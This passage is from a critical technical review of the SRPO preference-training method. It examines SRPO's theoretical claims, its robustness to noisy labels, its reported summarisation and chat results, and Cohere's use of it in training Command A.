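In the paper's experiments, the reference model's outputs probably resemble the answers in the preference pairs more closely for summarisation than for chat. For summarisation, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the reference model on 116,000 human-written summaries from the same Reddit collection that supplied the 93,000 preference pairs. For chat, they fine-tuned it on ShareGPT-Vicuna and took the preference pairs from UltraFeedback, whose answers come from various chatbots.

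A reference model that tends to copy causes a different problem, because the generator would barely move from its starting point. If the reference model returned the given answer 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time, $Z$ would be almost equal for all three answers, and SRPO's optimum at $\beta=1$ would be about (0.34, 0.32, 0.34). Copying is a realistic worry for models that haven't been trained to revise. In all three sets of sample summaries that Choi and colleagues print, the DPO model returned its own summary unchanged.

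Even so, depending on the reference model instead of $\mu$ has advantages. Developers choose the reference model, can sample from it, and can replace it if its revisions are poor. Choi and colleagues note that developers often have no direct access to $\mu$, especially when they use someone else's dataset. If they knew $\mu$, they could correct IPO by giving more weight to rare pairs, but SRPO doesn't need this correction.

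The new dependence is also weaker when $\beta$ is small. Replacing the uniform reference reviser with the skewed one multiplies the probability of each revision by between 0.45 and 2.1. $Z$ changes by a factor in the same range, so the odds between any two answers can change by a factor of at most 4.7, however small $\beta$ is. IPO has no such limit: the same change in $\mu$ shifts its odds between $y_0$ and $y_2$ by a factor of 5 at $\beta=0.1$ and about ten million at $\beta=0.01$. At $\beta=0.1$, the results are:

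| Method and what is skewed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SRPO, reference reviser | (0.13, 0.01, 0.87) | (0.15, 0.01, 0.84) |
| IPO, μ | (0.37, 0.01, 0.62) | (0.74, 0.01, 0.25) |

With the skewed reviser, SRPO puts $y_0$ first only if $\beta$ is above about 0.37. Choi and colleagues used 0.01 for summarisation, and at that value the effect would vanish in an example this small. But real answers are long, and two reference models can give the same text probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude. The limit on the change in odds may then be too loose to offer any protection.

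Some developers also repeat preference training in rounds, each time using new answers from the latest model and an updated reference model. Chen and colleagues prove that under IPO and DPO, such loops can concentrate almost all probability on one answer, or keep cycling when preferences form a cycle. They do not analyse SRPO. Because SRPO's optimum does not depend on $\mu$, it would remove one source of feedback, but the updated reference model would still affect the optimum both directly and through $Z$.

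Like SRPO, the Nash method of Munos and colleagues has a solution that does not depend on $\mu$. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this, but object that the Nash method relies on a learned reward function (in fact a preference model), which may depend on $\mu$. A similar objection applies to SRPO. Its network has to learn people's preferences from answers that $\mu$ produced, and with limited data it will learn them best for the kinds of answers that $\mu$ produces often.

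### New answers, new prompts and new preferences

The theorem covers one kind of change, in which a different model writes the answers in the training data but the prompts and people's preferences stay the same. For example, if a developer replaced an old dataset with one whose answers came from a stronger model, SRPO would give the same result with either dataset, provided the three conditions held.

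The theorem doesn't cover new prompts. The min-max objective is defined separately for each prompt and doesn't connect the best answer to one prompt with the best answer to another. The paper's abstract obscures this by calling the solution "independent of the training task", where "task" means the distribution that generated the preference data, as the introduction explains. In ordinary usage, going from Reddit posts to news articles is a change of task, and it changes the prompts, the possible answers and perhaps what people want from a summary. Choi and colleagues tested such a change on the XSum news dataset, and only experiments of that kind can show whether SRPO helps there. Cohere's *Command A* report goes further than the theorem in stating that independence from the sampling distribution "ensures greater generalisation and stability in varied deployment scenarios".

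SRPO might still transfer well to new prompts if, as Choi and colleagues argue, the relation between a worse and a better answer is easier to learn than the best answer itself. A habit such as adding a missing fact could carry over from Reddit posts to news. This is a plausible hypothesis about how networks learn, but it doesn't follow from the absence of $\mu$ in a formula. Transfer could also suffer because, after training, the reviser reads the generator's answers, which may contain different mistakes from those in the data. Kumar and colleagues found that this mismatch hurt models they had fine-tuned on fixed corrections.

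The theorem also assumes that the labels reflect the preferences the developer cares about. If people's preferences change, $Z$ changes and so does the optimum. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, every preference probability moves towards one half, and the optimum is the one that clean labels would give with $\beta/(1-2\varepsilon)$ in place of $\beta$. With 20% of labels flipped, the model behaves as if the penalty were about 1.7 times as heavy. The same holds for IPO, so SRPO is no more robust to random errors. Systematic errors are worse. If labellers chose $y_0$ over $y_2$ 70% of the time because $y_0$ was longer, SRPO's optimum in the example with uniform reference models would become (0.41, 0.26, 0.33), and no choice of $\mu$ would reveal the mistake.

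Other methods address unreliable labels directly. *ROPO* (ICML 2025) filters out suspect comparisons and reduces the influence of uncertain ones during training. *RE-PO* (ICLR 2026) weights the data by the estimated probability that each label is correct, which raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7.0%. Distributionally robust versions of DPO minimise the worst loss over all data distributions within a fixed distance of the observed one, which can protect against moderate changes in prompts or preferences as well as sampled answers.

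## Reported results and use in Cohere's Command A

### Summaries of Reddit posts and news articles

In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on human-written summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They then trained separate copies with SRPO, DPO and IPO for five epochs on 93,000 preference pairs from the same dataset. The trained models summarised 1,024 new Reddit posts and 1,024 news articles from XSum, a dataset not used in training. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one, with a win counting as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

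On XSum, SRPO's win rate reached about 90% after five revisions, 15.2 points above DPO. Its lead over DPO grew with the number of revisions and then levelled off:

| Revisions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over DPO (points) | 10.5 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 14.9 |

More than two thirds of SRPO's final lead over DPO is already present in its first summaries, before any revision. The figures imply a win rate of about 75% for DPO and 85% for SRPO's first summaries, and five rounds of revision added about five points.

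On Reddit posts, the gap between the methods was smaller, and SRPO did best after four revisions. Choi and colleagues expected the smaller gap, since robustness matters less when the test data resembles the training data. The XSum result is evidence that SRPO transfers well to a new kind of text, but it doesn't confirm the theorem, which doesn't cover new prompts.

Revising didn't improve the DPO and IPO models' summaries. These models had never trained on the reviser's prompt, which doesn't ask for a better summary. The comparison shows that SRPO teaches a model how to respond to this prompt, but it doesn't test how well a DPO model would revise if asked to.

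The training settings may also have favoured SRPO. Choi and colleagues took DPO's settings from the original DPO paper, with $\beta=0.1$ and a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$. SRPO and IPO had $\beta=0.01$ and twice that learning rate. Choi and colleagues don't mention tuning DPO for this experiment. IPO is a better control than DPO because it has the same $\beta$, learning rate and type of loss as SRPO. SRPO also clearly beat IPO on XSum, though by less than it beat DPO, but Choi and colleagues don't report the size of its margin over IPO.

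The error bars come from 20 random draws of 512 of the 1,024 test items, and show how much the result depends on which items are used. With 1,024 items and a win rate near 90%, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so the choice of items can't explain a 15-point lead. It could explain some of the changes between successive revisions, the largest of which is 1.6 points. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if the model were retrained.

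One of the printed examples also appears to contain an error. The article is about a Welsh council that removed personal items from graves, and SRPO summarises it correctly, but the DPO and IPO summaries are about Vicky Pryce, who took speeding points for the former MP Chris Huhne. Two separately trained models are unlikely to invent the same unrelated court case, so their summaries were probably generated from another article.

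The win rates are still sound if the mix-up affected only the printed table. If it also affected the evaluation, DPO's score is too low, because a summary of the wrong article would almost always lose. One mismatch in every eight articles would produce the whole 10.5-point lead. Nothing else suggests an error that large, and in the other printed XSum example all three models summarise the right article. The paper's XSum footnote also links to a different dataset, XL-Sum, which makes the test harder to repeat.

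### Answers to chat prompts

The other experiment used a newer model and harder prompts. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 53,000 chat examples, then trained it for one pass over 64,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Besides DPO and IPO, they tested two variants of DPO. RPO adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers, and SimPO uses no reference model. This time they searched for a good $\beta$ and learning rate for every method. GPT-4o judged the models' answers to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same base model.

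SRPO won 56% of comparisons after one revision, the highest rate of any method. According to the abstract, it led DPO and IPO by 4 points without revision and by 6 points after one. With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so SRPO probably beats Meta's model, but its 4-point lead over DPO and IPO could be partly due to chance.

Further revisions lowered every model's win rate, including SRPO's, so the best number of revisions was five for news, four for Reddit posts and one for chat. Since SRPO has no stopping rule, a developer would have to test each kind of task to find the best number.

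Choi and colleagues also compared SRPO directly with each of the other methods:

| SRPO's opponent | Neither model revises | Both models revise once |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.67% | 67.50% |
| IPO | 51.10% | 57.50% |
| RPO | 51.30% | 58.30% |
| SimPO | 63.10% | 74.90% |

Without revision, only the win over SimPO is clearly larger than chance would produce. The larger numbers in the last column are harder to interpret because SRPO is the only method that trained the model to revise. If revising made DPO's answers worse, SRPO's win rate would rise even if its own answers stayed the same. A fairer test would compare SRPO's revised answers with DPO's first answers, since a developer using DPO would have no reason to ask for revisions that made the answers worse.

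### Averaging over answer length

In the chat experiment, Choi and colleagues divided each log-ratio in the loss by the number of tokens in the answer, both for SRPO and for DPO, IPO and RPO, to account for large differences in answer length. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a 500-token answer contributes ten times as many terms as a 50-token one. The idea comes from *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn et al., 2024), which all five SRPO authors co-wrote.

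If every answer had the same length $L$, averaging would have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $L$. This helps explain why $\beta$ was 1.3 for chat and 0.01 for summarisation. The two settings are equivalent for 130-token answers, since $1.3/130 = 0.01$.

When lengths vary, averaging changes the solution. Setting the reviser-only loss to zero now gives

$$r_\dagger(y'|y)=|y'|\left(\frac{p(y'\succ y|x)}{\beta}-c(y,x)\right),$$

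where $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the revision and $c(y,x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The sampling distribution $\mu$ is still absent, and the same is true of the generator's solution. But a longer revision now has a larger log-ratio, positive or negative, than a shorter one that people like equally well. The trained model therefore no longer solves the min-max problem as stated, although it keeps the independence from $\mu$.

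### Which loss does the work

For summarisation, Choi and colleagues also tried $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The model nearly matched the best result with the reviser-only loss ($\alpha=1$) but did worse with the joint loss alone ($\alpha=0$). Combining the two losses improved slightly on the reviser-only loss, mainly on XSum. Revision helped more as $\alpha$ rose.

This suggests that most of the benefit comes from the reviser-only loss, the simpler half of the method. That loss is IPO with an answer added to the prompt, so a developer could get most of the reported gain by turning preference pairs into revision examples and applying an existing loss. The results of Zeng and colleagues' ARIES, which doesn't use the joint loss, also suggest that the joint loss adds little.

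The best results came from values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the only ones for which the theorem holds. That agrees with the theory, but the differences are small and the paper doesn't mention repeated runs. It also doesn't state which $\alpha$ produced its main results.

Judging by the range of the plot, even the weakest setting seems to have stayed above 80% on XSum, compared with about 75% for DPO. Part of SRPO's lead may therefore come from something all four settings share, such as the squared-error loss or the higher learning rate. It may also come from additional training, since SRPO processes about three times as many answers per preference pair. Training an IPO model for three times as long would help separate these explanations.

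### Longer answers and extra computation

Language models acting as judges often prefer longer answers, and some benchmarks correct for this. Choi and colleagues report neither the length of the summaries nor a win rate corrected for length. In their three examples, SRPO's revised summaries have 36 to 40 words, while the human-written ones have 19 to 21. Revision lengthened two of SRPO's three summaries. One of these, about graves, grew from 20 words to 36 when SRPO added a minister's reason for rejecting a petition.

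That is useful information, but a judge biased toward length would reward it too. Length is less likely to explain the lead over DPO, whose summaries in the other two examples are almost as long as SRPO's. It could account for some of the gain from revision and for the high win rates of all the models against human-written summaries.

Revision also takes more computation. A model that revises five times writes six summaries, five of them from a longer prompt. With the same computation, a DPO model could write six separate summaries and a reward model could pick the best (a technique called best-of-N). The paper doesn't compare the two approaches, so it doesn't show that revising is the best use of the extra computation. SRPO does have the advantage of not needing a reward model to choose among answers.

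### How Cohere used SRPO in Command A

Cohere used SRPO at two points in training Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model for businesses that it described in an April 2025 report. It first trained a general instruction-following model, then made six specialist models from it for code, safety, mathematics, many languages, long documents and answering from retrieved sources. It merged the specialists by averaging their weights, trained six more from the result and merged those too. A last stage, called polishing, repaired damage from merging and brought the model's style closer to what people like.

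For the instruction-following model, Cohere compared SRPO with DPO, IPO and SLiC, another way to train on preference pairs. *Command A* states that SRPO "performs best across evaluation tasks", but gives no scores. Every specialist model started from the instruction-following model, so SRPO influenced all of them.

The data may have suited SRPO especially well. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt and rewrote the better one if it fell short of the top rating. Cohere included these rewrites in the preference pairs. An answer paired with its rewrite is a direct example of revision, whereas two separately sampled answers may have little in common.

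Cohere chose other methods for most of the specialists:

| Part of training | Method |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following model | SRPO |
| Languages | DPO |
| Safety | IPO, with an equally weighted fine-tuning loss |
| Code, mathematics, tool use | Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG) |
| Polishing | SRPO, alternating with CoPG |

CoPG is a reinforcement-learning method that can use numerical rewards, such as the share of software tests that a program passes. For safety, Cohere found that IPO and DPO performed about equally well and SLiC did worse. *Command A* does not mention trying SRPO for safety.

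Polishing began with ordinary fine-tuning on the best of four answers the model wrote to each prompt, as scored by Cohere's reward model. Cohere then applied SRPO, with length-averaged log-likelihoods, to pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. It added pairs in which one answer was correct, passed its tests or followed every instruction and the other did not. Next, it switched to CoPG on new answers from the current model, and alternated between the two methods until human ratings stopped improving. According to Cohere, alternating made training more stable because one method tended to correct any damage done by the other.

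SRPO's theoretical advantages mattered little for the polishing data. Cohere's reward model is a Bradley–Terry model, so the pairs built from its scores contained no cyclic preferences for SRPO to handle. The higher-scoring answer also always won, so the labels looked unanimous. Unanimous labels are a problem for DPO, but IPO handles them as well as SRPO does. Cohere says it chose SRPO for its "robustness and its self-refinement abilities", but reports no test of either in Command A.

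People did prefer the polished model. Annotators compared Command A with OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 800 prompts, before and after polishing:

| Prompts | Win rate before polishing | Win rate after polishing |
|---|---|---|
| General (350) | 43.2% | 50.4% |
| Reasoning (150) | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Code (300) | 30.0% | 46.8% |

The gain on code is well beyond what chance would produce, but the other two gains are less certain given the number of prompts. These results come from human judgements of a large model, which the SRPO paper lacks. However, they measure the combined effect of fine-tuning, SRPO and CoPG, and Cohere did not publish results with SRPO left out or replaced by DPO.

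Cohere's report also doesn't show whether Command A is good at revising its answers. It describes how SRPO makes repeated revision possible, but doesn't mention using it in any evaluation. The skill may have weakened during training, since Cohere merged in specialists trained by other methods, and the CoPG rounds trained the model on its answers to prompts. The report doesn't describe any revision practice in those rounds. The appendix lists settings for several specialists, including $\beta=0.03$ for IPO and $\beta=0.2$ for DPO, but no $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for SRPO, so outsiders can't reproduce this part of the training.

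Cohere's choice of SRPO is meaningful because the company had alternatives and a commercial reason to pick the one that worked best. However, it is not independent confirmation, since four of the five SRPO authors also co-wrote *Command A*, and the fifth, Pietquin, appears in its acknowledgements.
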